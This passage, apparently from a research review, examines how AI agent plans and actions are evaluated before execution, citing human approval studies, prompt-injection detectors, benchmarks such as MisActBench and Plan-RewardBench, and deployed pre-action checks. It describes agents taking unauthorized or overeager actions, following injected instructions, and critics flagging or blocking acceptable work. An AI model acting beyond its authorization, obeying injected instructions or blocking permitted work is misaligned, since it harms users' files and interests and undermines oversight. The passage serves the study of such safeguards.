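| Weak solver (θ = −1) | 38% | 18% |

Suppose plan A is better for everyone, but only weak solvers get plan A and only strong solvers get plan B. The raw success rates are then 38% and 62%, so plan B looks better. Item response theory avoids this mistake by estimating each person's skill from all the questions they answered.

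With the more helpful plan in each pair identified, Balepur and colleagues counted how often various judges had picked it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences, by majority | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| A GPT-4o agent's own success with each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |

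The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because each plan was executed only about seven times and the estimates of which plan helped more must sometimes be wrong. If those estimates were right 80% of the time and people's preferences 60% of the time, with independent errors, the two would agree in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of pairs, which is about what people achieved on trivia. Even 60% accuracy would be low for a label that developers treat as the truth.

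Another result doesn't depend on estimating each plan's quality. Balepur and colleagues compared people who happened to get the plan they had picked with people who got the other one. Accuracy and speed were about the same in both groups. This rules out defending preferences on the grounds that people differ and each person knows what works for them.

People favoured shorter plans and plans with fewer steps, and on trivia they favoured plans that repeated words from the question. Visible features like these explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences but almost none of the variation in how much a maths plan helped.

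Many faults appeared only when someone tried to follow the plan. One trivia question asked about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works. People preferred a plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". But a web search for the hit led them to *John Carter*, a flop. In a sample of 100 failed attempts by people and the agent using unhelpful plans, most errors came from carrying out a correct step badly.

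The most worrying result for plan evaluators is that the six reward models picked the plan that worked better for the agent in only 39% to 43% of maths pairs and 35% to 43% of trivia pairs. Choosing the plan with the lower score would have been right more often. On trivia, this is partly because the models tended to prefer plans with more steps, while the agent did better with fewer. These reward models learned from preferences about text in general, so a model trained on plans might do better.

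The study is a limited guide to agents that act for a user. People carried out the plans in most of it, and agents fail in different ways. Each question also had a single right answer and almost no personal context. A preference in Planorama is a forecast of which plan will work, and people were bad at these forecasts. The user with the audit, however, doesn't need to forecast anything to know that the auditors want the records. Preferences are therefore weak evidence of whether a plan will work, but they may still be good evidence of what a user values when the plan makes its consequences clear.

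### What an approval click records

Approval logs are easier to collect than preferences or experimental results, because agents already ask for permission and software can record every answer. But Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and most of the approved prompts are for routine commands.

To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

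| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They also became less attentive over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. People may take more care with their own files. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were obviously dangerous, which favoured a classifier with written rules against destructive actions. The result therefore shows little about commands that are dangerous only because of the user's circumstances, such as an audit. Even so, these caveats can't fully account for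 an 86% approval rate for obviously dangerous commands.

To estimate roughly how useful a user's click is as a label, assume that 1% of commands are dangerous and that users approve 86.4% of those, as the testers did, and 97% of the harmless ones.

| What the log shows | Chance that the command was dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0% |
| The user approved it | 0.9% |
| The user refused it | 4.4% |

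An approval is almost no evidence that a command was safe. A refusal is more informative, but under these assumptions more than 95% of refused commands are harmless ones the user didn't want for some other reason. An evaluator trained to predict clicks could be right 97% of the time by approving everything. If it imitated the testers perfectly, it would have a false-negative rate of 86%. Claude Code's classifier did better because it applies written criteria to each command instead of imitating users.

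Practitioners describe the same habits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

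An approval prompt may give the user little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. A log might record those actions as approved even though nobody decided whether to allow each one.

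Even a considered approval doesn't show that an action was authorized. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action approved those 7 actions 40% of the time. They approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Many were presumably happy for the agent to make the call although the task had not authorized it, so their approvals are reasonable training labels for what people prefer but bad labels for what the task authorized.

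The interface also affected how often people approved actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, and mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. When it asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Part of that increase is a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action didn't see those prompts. Counting their automatic refusals and other people's automatic approvals, 60% of the actions still went ahead. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because all the late recruits were put in the one that wrote rules, but the result is still a reason not to pool clicks from different interfaces as if they measured the same thing.

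### Why a rejected plan may be worth more

Claude Code users' 39% rejection rate for plans, against 3% for single permission requests, is enough to make plan decisions potentially more useful for training. A label that almost always has the same value tells a model little. Information theory measures the most that a yes-or-no label can convey as

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

where q is the rejection rate. H is 0.19 bits for q = 0.03 and 0.96 bits for q = 0.39. A plan decision can therefore carry up to five times as much information as a decision on a single command. How much it does carry depends on whether the user was paying attention.

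Users will probably pay more attention to a plan than to permission prompts, because a plan usually arrives once, before the work starts, while prompts interrupt the work repeatedly. A plan also gives the user more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews how agents ask for approval and finds that abstract plans and previews of file changes are the most informative presentations. Most prompts in deployed products show a single line of raw command text, which is the least informative. A user who reads "delete every file older than two years" can remember the audit, but may not realize that a line of shell code does the same thing.

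A rejected plan can also produce a nearly complete training example. If the user writes "compress them instead, the auditors need those records" and accepts the next version, the log holds the context, both plans, the user's choice and the reason for it. Reward models train on pairs like this. When a user refuses a command, the log usually holds only the command and the refusal.

Plan rejections have their own weaknesses as labels. Anthropic doesn't report why users reject plans, and some users may have realized they had asked for the wrong thing only when they read the plan. An evaluator that treats every rejected plan as bad will also learn to block work that merely wasn't to the user's taste. Approvals are even weaker labels. Someone who approves a forty-step plan probably hasn't considered every step, and Planorama gives little reason to think they could tell whether the plan would work.

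A developer with access to such logs could use each rejection with a stated reason as a label for that reason alone. For example, "the auditors need those records" would count against deleting the records but not against compressing files in general. Approvals of single commands are better treated as missing labels than as positive ones. A careful reviewer who sees the full context and each command's effects could then label a random sample of commands. The sample has to include approved commands, because users approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

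## How plan evaluators are tested

A developer can test an evaluator on cases with known answers, but the score depends heavily on the cases chosen. An evaluator may be good at comparing finished runs or catching prompt injection but unable to tell which user a plan suits. The two most detailed benchmarks so far cover finished runs and single actions.

### Comparing finished runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 trajectory pairs. Both trajectories in a pair are attempts at the same task with the same tools, and the evaluator has to pick the better one.

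Despite its name, the benchmark contains only executed trajectories. Each one includes the agent's tool calls and their results, so an evaluator can check the agent's claims against those results. This helps in choosing among completed attempts, but a plan evaluator judges a plan before the agent acts, so it has no results to check.

| Family | Pairs | What the better run does | Agreement between two people (κ) |
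|---|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Completes every subtask under the latest constraints, without invented results or repeated calls | 0.71 |
| Robust error recovery | 361 | Works out why a call failed and changes something before retrying | 0.75 |
| Tool irrelevance or unavailability | 275 | Answers directly or admits that it lacks a tool | 0.81 |
| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuses harmful requests in time and harmless ones not at all | 0.86 |

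Natural runs by various models make up 70% of the candidate trajectories. Another 22% are perturbations, most of them good runs in which a language model made one small change for the worse. These small edits alter only the text that the agent shows the user, so each edited run looks much like the original. The remaining 8% contain faults inserted by fixed rules, such as a dropped budget limit.

Three model judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues used the median. After a further review of ties and large disagreements, Wang and colleagues discarded the cases that were still ambiguous. Two people then independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs. They agreed well, partly because the ambiguous cases had been removed. The κ values measure the two people's agreement with each other, not with the model judges' labels.

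The two runs in a test pair can differ only slightly. In one complex-planning pair, the user asks for the sum of 5, 10 and 15, then for the solution of an equation that uses the total. Both runs answer correctly, but one is worse because it later adds the three numbers again for no reason.

The next table gives the best evaluator of each kind, plus GPT-5. Guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | Kind | Average of seven groups | Hardest multi-turn planning | Safety refusal |
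|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General language model | 70.0% | 68.8% | 55.9% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model that returns a score | 69.2% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| RRM-32B | Generative reward model | 66.5% | 62.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | General language model | 68.5% | 45.8% | 84.8% |

No kind of evaluator is clearly best. The hardest planning group has only 73 pairs and the refusal group 51, so differences of several points in those columns may be noise. GPT-5's 39-point gap between the two groups is too large to be noise, so a single average is a poor guide to what an evaluator is good at. Qwen-Plus also generated some of the runs in the benchmark, which is another reason to give its narrow lead little weight.

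Accuracy was highest on runs of 16 to 20 turns and fell on longer ones. Beyond 30 turns, general language models dropped from 71.8% to 65.8%, and reward models that return a score dropped from 64.8% to 52.0%, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues also report that several evaluators did worse than chance on inputs above 32,000 tokens. That result probably comes from very few pairs, because the longest single run has just under 30,000 tokens and only an evaluator that reads both runs together could receive an input that long.

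When the user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the run that had completed the original request. In the shared drive example, such a judge would favour a run that completed the deletion after the user had mentioned the audit. But the benchmark can't measure sensitivity to the user in general, because Wang and colleagues keep the user's intent the same within each pair.

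### Judging actions before they run

MisActBench tests whether an evaluator can judge an action before it is executed, though it covers only single actions. Ning and colleagues built the benchmark around their three-part definition of an aligned action. It has 2,264 human-labelled actions from 558 runs in which an agent operated a computer through its screen. Of these actions, 1,000 are misaligned: 562 follow injected instructions, 210 cause harm through the agent's own error, and 228 are merely irrelevant to the task.

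The evaluator receives the user's task, the history, the current screenshot and the proposed action. The annotators could also look at the screen after the action. This is a sensible way to test a plan evaluator, because the annotators could label actions with hindsight that the evaluator doesn't have.

Ning and colleagues also built an evaluator called DeAction, which works in three stages:

1. In the fast check, a language model decides whether the action is an obvious step towards the user's goal, with a one-sentence reason. If it is, the action runs.
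2. Any other action goes to a structured analysis. The model looks for injected instructions on the screen, explains what the action does, predicts its result, and then decides whether the action and result fit the task.
3. If the verdict is "misaligned", the agent receives the analysis as feedback and proposes another action. It can revise up to three times.

DeAction replaces old screenshots with a short written summary of each completed step. In a test on a quarter of the actions, detection was better with the summaries than with the screenshots, and the time per step fell from 18 to 11 seconds.

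The best version, which used GPT-5.1 Thinking, had a precision of 89.9%, meaning that 89.9% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. It caught 76.8% of misaligned actions (its recall) and missed the other 23.2% (its false-negative rate). Ning and colleagues compared it with two older methods, Task Shield and InferAct, running on the same model. The last column is calculated from their figures and the number of aligned actions.

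| Method | Precision | Recall | Acceptable actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 7% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 37% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 44% |

The older methods caught nearly as many misaligned actions but flagged far more acceptable ones. InferAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96.0% of the misaligned actions but also flagged about 81% of the acceptable ones.

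Both methods were used for a task they were not designed for. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents Task Shield, a defense against prompt injection that extracts the user's instructions and scores how much each proposed tool call contributes to them. A call with a total score of zero is considered misaligned. This suits calls made in text, such as one to email a named person. In that setting, with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of one standard attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. A click at some position on the screen is much harder to match to an instruction, and many necessary clicks contribute only indirectly.

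InferAct, introduced in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024), infers the agent's task from its behaviour, then checks whether completing that task would fulfil the user's request. If not, it can also check whether the agent is on the right track. Fang and colleagues meant it to run only before preselected critical actions, such as clicking "Buy Now", because by then the agent has usually done enough to reveal its task. Early in a run, a few clicks could fit many tasks, so the inferred task will often be wrong.

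Models can also raise concerns the user never mentioned. When a household agent was about to heat an apple, GPT-4 Turbo questioned whether to slice it first. The benchmark counted this as a false positive, but Fang and colleagues point out that such concerns could be valuable in real use.

DeAction's prompt also lists many of the exceptions in the annotators' instructions, such as harmless clicks, indirect steps and attempts to recover from errors. The older methods used their own criteria, with some changes for computer use. Part of DeAction's lead therefore probably comes from the overlap between its prompt and the annotators' instructions.

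DeAction's precision would also be much lower in ordinary use, where misaligned actions are rarer than in the benchmark, which has 44%. If 1% of actions were misaligned and the error rates stayed the same, about 10% of DeAction's objections would be correct.

DeAction caught 90% of the actions that followed injected instructions, 74% of the harmful mistakes and 68% of the irrelevant actions. This breakdown apparently comes from a different run. Harmful mistakes and irrelevant actions are closer to what a plan evaluator has to find when nobody is attacking the agent.

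Ning and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work by running agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

| Agent | No check | DeAction | Task Shield | InferAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.7% | not run | not run |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 26.0% | 30.7% | not run | not run |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 39.6% | 36.6% | 36.5% |

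DeAction had no consistent effect on task success. The figures for agents without a check come from a public leaderboard, so small differences may be due to set-up. The comparison among the three methods is more reliable, and DeAction did 3 points better than the other two. On 50 separate tasks with injected instructions, it cut the attackers' success rate from 32–60% to 2–6%, depending on the agent.

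These runs used a faster model, GPT-5.1 Instant, which raises more false alarms. DeAction flagged 15.9% of steps on OSWorld, where there were no attackers, and many of those flags were probably mistaken. The agent could apparently still do ordinary work because a flag led to another attempt. In 76% of flagged cases, DeAction approved a new action within two revisions.

### The context-swap test

In MisActBench, the user context is little more than the task instruction, so an evaluator could do well without learning anything about how users differ. The way to test whether an evaluator accounts for those differences is to keep the plan fixed and change the user's context so that the correct verdict changes.

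Take a plan p that is right in context c₁ and wrong in context c₂. The test includes both cases. An evaluator that ignores context must give p the same verdict twice, so it is right once and wrong once. Over any number of such pairs its accuracy is exactly 50%, however much it knows about plans in general. If it decides at random and approves p with probability q, its expected accuracy is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

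Ordinary test sets offer no such guarantee, because an evaluator can score well on them by always giving the commoner verdict.

Counting the pairs in which both verdicts are right is also useful. An evaluator that ignores context and always gives p the same verdict scores zero. One that guesses independently each time gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

Even when the context is swapped, an evaluator could still get the shared-drive pair right without reading the plan, by blocking every plan whenever the context mentions an audit. Adding a second plan with the opposite verdicts prevents this shortcut. For example, one user might need to keep the old files in any form for an audit, while another has a legal duty to erase them.

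| User's context | Delete the old files | Compress the old files |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors need them | Block | Allow |
| The user must erase them | Allow | Block |

An evaluator that ignores the context gets two of the four right, and so does one that ignores the plan. Combining the two shortcuts isn't enough either. Suppose that the evaluator adds a score a for the context to a score b for the plan, and allows anything above a threshold t. With 1 for the audit and for deletion, and 2 for the duty to erase and for compression, the two "allow" cells require

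a₁ + b₂ > t and a₂ + b₁ > t,

while the two "block" cells require

a₁ + b₁ < t and a₂ + b₂ < t.

Adding the first two inequalities gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 2t, and adding the last two gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ < 2t. These contradict each other, so this evaluator gets at most three of the four right. Getting all four right requires the interaction term g(c, p) from the reward model.

Choi and Kwon (2026) ran a closely related test on 12 language models in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*. The models chose one of four actions in each of 351 dilemmas, then chose again after an update that made a different action best. For example, a rule against interfering with files is no longer safe advice once a malicious process is encrypting the file server.

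On dilemmas about limited resources, Llama-3.1-8B was right 96.0% of the time before the update and 12.0% after it. Its average, 54%, is close to what a model would get by ignoring the update. Qwen3-32B scored 93.6% before the update and 85.6% after it, so a test without the updates would have ranked the smaller Llama model higher.

Choi and Kwon also examined written explanations of wrong answers from 11 models. For ten of the models, every explanation acknowledged the update, yet the model still chose the old action. A generative verifier's reasoning may therefore mention the audit even if the audit did not affect its verdict, and only a swap can show whether it did.

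These models were choosing actions, and the updates changed the situation rather than the user. In a small follow-up on 24 agent scenarios, guardrails that judged only the action caught none of the harmful choices, while a validator that also considered the state of the environment caught all 24. This mainly confirms that an evaluator can't use context it doesn't have, because the scenarios were built to require information about the environment.

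A swap test also needs controls. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents in simulated companies, includes a 28-task study with three kinds of change. The first flips only the fact that determines whether an action is authorized, keeping the request and requester the same. The second hides that fact. The third changes names, identifiers and the order of records, which shouldn't affect the decision. On the shared drive, the equivalent changes would be to end the audit, remove the message about it, and rename the auditor. An evaluator that changed its verdict when the auditor was renamed would be reacting to wording.

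Pochampally's matched pairs apply the same idea to authorization, but they too test agents' willingness to act.

### Whether a trained evaluator uses the profile

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a context-swap test of a trained evaluator. It gives an evaluator a prescription and a patient profile with 20 fields, and asks whether the prescription is safe for that patient. Ibuprofen, for instance, is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes warfarin. The 5,001 cases cover 87 drugs, each with both safe and unsafe cases. About half of the safe cases contain something that looks risky but isn't.

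The best untrained model was right 84.1% of the time with the patient's profile, but Khosravi and colleagues found that removing the profile hardly changed untrained models' accuracy. The wording of the cases evidently gave away many of the answers, so a model could get a respectable score while making little use of the patient's details. If the cases had come in balanced pairs with identical prescriptions, a model that ignored those details would have scored 50%.

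Models trained with patient profiles beat those trained the same way without them by 12 to 20 percentage points, and the best model reached 94.5%. Khosravi and colleagues also removed profiles and swapped them between cases to confirm that the improvement came from the patient information and not from training alone.

This is good evidence that an evaluator can learn to apply personal context to a single action. But the deciding fact is in a labelled field, and published drug references describe what follows from it. An informal message about an audit has no label marking the deciding fact and no published reference explaining its consequences.

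### Probabilities, unfamiliar cases and results

An evaluator that passes the swap test may still give bad probabilities. It is calibrated if, among the plans to which it gives a 90% chance of acceptance, users accept about 90%. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into groups with similar probabilities and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share accepted in group b − average probability in group b|,

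where n_b is the number of predictions in group b. Suppose that an evaluator gives 60 plans a probability of 0.9 and 40 plans a probability of 0.2, and that users accept 45 of the first group and 12 of the second. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

Fang and colleagues measured calibration error for several detectors of misaligned actions. On web shopping with GPT-4 Turbo, InferAct was slightly better than a plain probability at separating good purchases from bad ones, but its calibration error was higher (0.390 versus 0.323). Both errors are far too large for either output to serve as E(c, p).

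Calibration can't replace the swap test. If half the plans in a test set are good, an evaluator that gives every plan a 0.5 probability of being good has zero calibration error but can't tell good plans from bad ones. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) collects a verdict and a stated confidence for each of 106 scenarios involving single workplace actions. Researchers could use it to measure calibration, but splitting the scenarios into ten confidence groups would leave only about ten in each.

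A test for general agents should also use people and kinds of task that were absent from training. Otherwise the evaluator may have memorized that one user dislikes deletion, or that one kind of task usually ends badly. Khosravi and colleagues kept every test drug out of the training set, which rules out memorized verdicts on those drugs.

The hardest requirement to meet is a label based on the plan's outcome. Somebody has to carry out the plan, preferably on a copy of the user's files, and ask the user about the results. Asking people which plan looks better takes less work, but in Planorama their choices barely predicted which plan would help.

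Model judges don't solve this problem. In Shah's planning tasks, GPT-4o judged whether each written plan respected the user's constraints. When a Claude model judged a sample of the same plans, the two agreed only modestly on individual constraints (κ = 0.291), and GPT-4o's scores were consistently higher. Both had the task, the user's context and the whole plan, as a plan evaluator would. At least one must often have been wrong, and only human labels could show which.

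### Whether the check is better than no check

A critic that accurately predicts failure can still make an agent perform worse. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that predicts whether an agent's run will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, so it would rate a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time. When the critic intervened during runs, one model's success rate fell by 26 percentage points, while another's hardly changed.

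Vasudev and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between rescuing runs that would have failed and disrupting runs that would have succeeded. Let s be the success rate without the check, r the share of failing runs that the check rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

(1 − s)r − sd.

If an evaluator turns 30% of failures into successes (r) and 10% of successes into failures (d), an agent that succeeds 20% of the time gains 22 percentage points, while one that succeeds 80% of the time loses 2. A developer therefore needs to repeat the test when the planner improves. The formula also counts all failures equally, although a check that prevents one disastrous deletion may be worth a few lost tasks.

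Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before deployment. In their experiments, the pilot correctly predicted whether intervention would help, including a gain of 2.8 points on a benchmark where agents usually fail. But if an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the pilot will include only about ten failures from which to estimate r.

A fair comparison should also separate the evaluator's judgement from the benefit of having several plans to choose from. Wang and colleagues did this for finished runs on a benchmark of tool use, with four runs per task. Picking a run at random scored 49.3, using Qwen-Plus to pick scored 55.1, and always picking the best run would have scored 61.5. Using Qwen-Plus gave about half of the possible improvement over random selection. This method can't prevent a harmful action, such as deleting the audit records, because all four runs must finish before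 one is picked.

### What existing benchmarks cover

The table compares the benchmarks that come closest to testing plan evaluators. Huang and colleagues tested Safiron on Pre-Exec Bench, a set of plans with inserted risks.

| Benchmark | What is judged | Before execution | Right answer depends on the user | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-RewardBench | Finished trajectories | No | No | Model judges who read the tool results |
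| MisActBench | Single actions | Yes | Only through the task | People who could look at the next screen |
| Pre-Exec Bench | Whole plans | Yes | No | Inserted faults |
| MedGuardBench | Single prescriptions | Yes | Yes | Drug references |
| SimBench, by Shah | Whole plans | Yes | Yes | A model judge |

SimBench covers the right subject, but it tests planners, and it would need human labels before it could test evaluators. The requests Wu and colleagues used to test PSG-Agent also have answers that depend on the user, but PSG-Agent judges them before any plan exists.

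*AdaPlanBench* (2026) could supply another part of the missing test. In this benchmark, a planner drafts a plan and is then given constraints, including user preferences, that rule out an otherwise reasonable plan. It is scored on how well it adapts. A researcher could instead keep the first plan fixed and ask an evaluator to judge it with and without the constraint, which would turn each suitable task into a context swap.

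Such a test doesn't need to be very large. If an evaluator got both verdicts right in 70% of 200 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 76%, far above the 25% limit for guessing. Most of the work would be finding 200 contexts that real users recognize as their own and carrying out the plans to learn whether those users accept the results.

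## How a score becomes a decision in deployed agents

An evaluator may assign a plan an 89% chance of being bad, but the system using the evaluator still has to decide whether to run the plan, block it or ask the user. The best choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Run, block or ask

Let q be the probability that a plan is bad. If "bad" means that a fully informed user would reject the results, q is 1 − E(c, p). Let H be the cost of running a bad plan and B the cost of blocking a good one. Running the plan does harm only if it is bad, so its expected cost is qH. Blocking it wastes effort only if it is good, so the expected cost is (1 − q)B. Blocking is therefore better when

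qH > (1 − q)B,

which rearranges to

q > B / (B + H).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. With H = 99 and B = 1, it is 0.01, so the system should block any plan with more than a 1% chance of being bad. On the shared drive, this threshold would block the deletion even for the user without an audit, for whom q is 1 − 0.93 = 0.07.

A question to the user can avoid this. Suppose it costs A, and the user's answer is always right. Asking then costs A whatever q is, so it beats both running and blocking when

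A < qH and A < (1 − q)B.

With A = 0.2, the first condition holds when q is above 0.2/99, or about 0.002, and the second when q is below 0.8. The system should run plans with less than a 0.2% chance of being bad, block those with more than an 80% chance, and ask about the rest.

| Plan | q | Cost of running | Cost of blocking | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old files during the audit | 0.89 | 88.1 | 0.11 | 0.2 | Block |
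| Delete the old files with no audit | 0.07 | 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.2 | Ask |
| Remove an empty folder | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Run |

The two conditions can both hold only if A, the penalty for asking a question, is less than BH/(B + H), which is 0.99 here. Otherwise, there is no middle range.

Several papers from 2026 derive such rules. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers an agent that can only act or hand the decision to a person. It proves that exactly one confidence threshold minimizes the expected cost, which is 1 minus the ratio of the person's labor cost to the cost of an error. If the labor costs 0.2 and an error costs 99, the agent needs 99.8% confidence to act, which matches the 0.2% limit above. *CATWAY* (2026) derives two thresholds for robots that can execute a request, ask about it or refuse it.

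H should vary with the action, because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) works out an example for agents that respond to spoken commands. The agent needs 85% confidence before a reversible action, but 97% before an irreversible one where a mistake is ten times as bad. A system that moves old files to a recoverable trash folder can accept a higher q than one that erases them.

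The value of asking depends heavily on whether users answer correctly. If a user refuses only a share h of the bad plans, the expected loss from asking is A + q(1 − h)H, even if the user never refuses a good one. For the deletion with no audit, if h is 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's paid testers, that loss is about 6.2, which is barely better than running the plan and much worse than blocking it. The user would have to catch about 90% of bad plans for asking to be worthwhile. Users are far more likely to do that if the prompt reads "Do the auditors still need these files?" than if it shows a delete command.

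The rule also requires accurate probabilities near zero, because a plan with a 0.1% risk and one with a 1% risk call for different decisions. The detectors that Fang and colleagues tested had average calibration errors above 0.3, which is too inaccurate for a 0.2% limit. Developers can instead tune an evaluator's yes-or-no verdicts until the mix of errors is acceptable, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

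### Which questions are worth asking

A question can help only if some answer to it would change what the agent does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a formula. Let b be the agent's belief about what the user wants, and V(b) the expected value of the best action given that belief. If b_y is the agent's belief after hearing answer y, the value of a question is

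Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent asks only if this exceeds the cost of the question.

For the user without an audit, the best choice before asking is to block, with an expected loss of 0.93. A truthful answer about whether anyone needs the files reduces that loss to zero, so the question is worth 0.93. Asking whether the final report should be a table has no value for this decision, even if the agent is very unsure of the answer.

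In the experiments, a language model estimated the probabilities and simulated the user's answers. The tasks included guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its advantage over a fixed confidence threshold is that it asks more questions when the stakes are higher, such as when a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as a wrong guess about an animal.

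The formula leaves out the chance that the user will correct the agent afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes it. In a question-answering task where corrections were easy, the paper's system inferred that it was often better to answer at once and let the user object. In a household planning task without such corrections, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. General reasoning models asked for less clarification when set to a higher reasoning effort, so agents still need a rule about when to ask.

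These studies score the finished work of the agent that asks, not the verdicts of a separate evaluator. But an evaluator that can choose "ask" must also decide whether and when to do so.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents a missing piece of information at different points in a run. On a benchmark of short tool-use tasks, agents that learned the true goal after 10% of the run succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% if they never learned it. After 70% of the run, learning the goal made no difference. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through the run.

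This is a good reason to settle the goal before the agent starts acting. When the agents could choose when to ask questions, they mostly asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Many gaps are hard to notice before work begins. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A planner that sees only the request will probably miss most of what it should ask.

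The two findings are compatible if the agent explores first without changing anything. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in Claude Code that works this way. The agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the user's files until the user approves the plan. On the shared drive, the agent could find the auditor's folder while exploring and ask about it before deleting anything.

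Agents that explore don't always ask good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for asking about missing information without asking irrelevant questions. The model got better at both asking questions and solving tasks, and the gains carried over between databases and software.

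Questions also differ in how much effort they require from the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores this effort as one unit per question, plus up to one more if the question is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have found the answer itself. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

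Eight models then served simulated customers. Limiting each model to between one and three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. That trade is worthwhile when mistakes do little harm, but not when the missing question would have prevented an irreversible deletion. A fixed limit does not take H into account. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by a further 13% with little loss of reward. This check would stop an agent from asking whether there is an audit when the user has already mentioned one.

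### Four systems in use

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run checks before their agents act. Only the one in Jules, Google's coding agent, judges whole plans.

| System | What it judges | Model | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Each proposed action | A separate model built with Gemini | No accuracy figures |
| Jules's Planning Critic | Whole plans that no person will review | A second agent | 9.5% reduction in task failure rates |
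| Codex's Auto-review | Actions that need to leave the sandbox | GPT-5.4 Thinking, with low reasoning effort | Caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Actions that fixed rules don't settle | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, later Sonnet 5 | Missed 17% of real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones |

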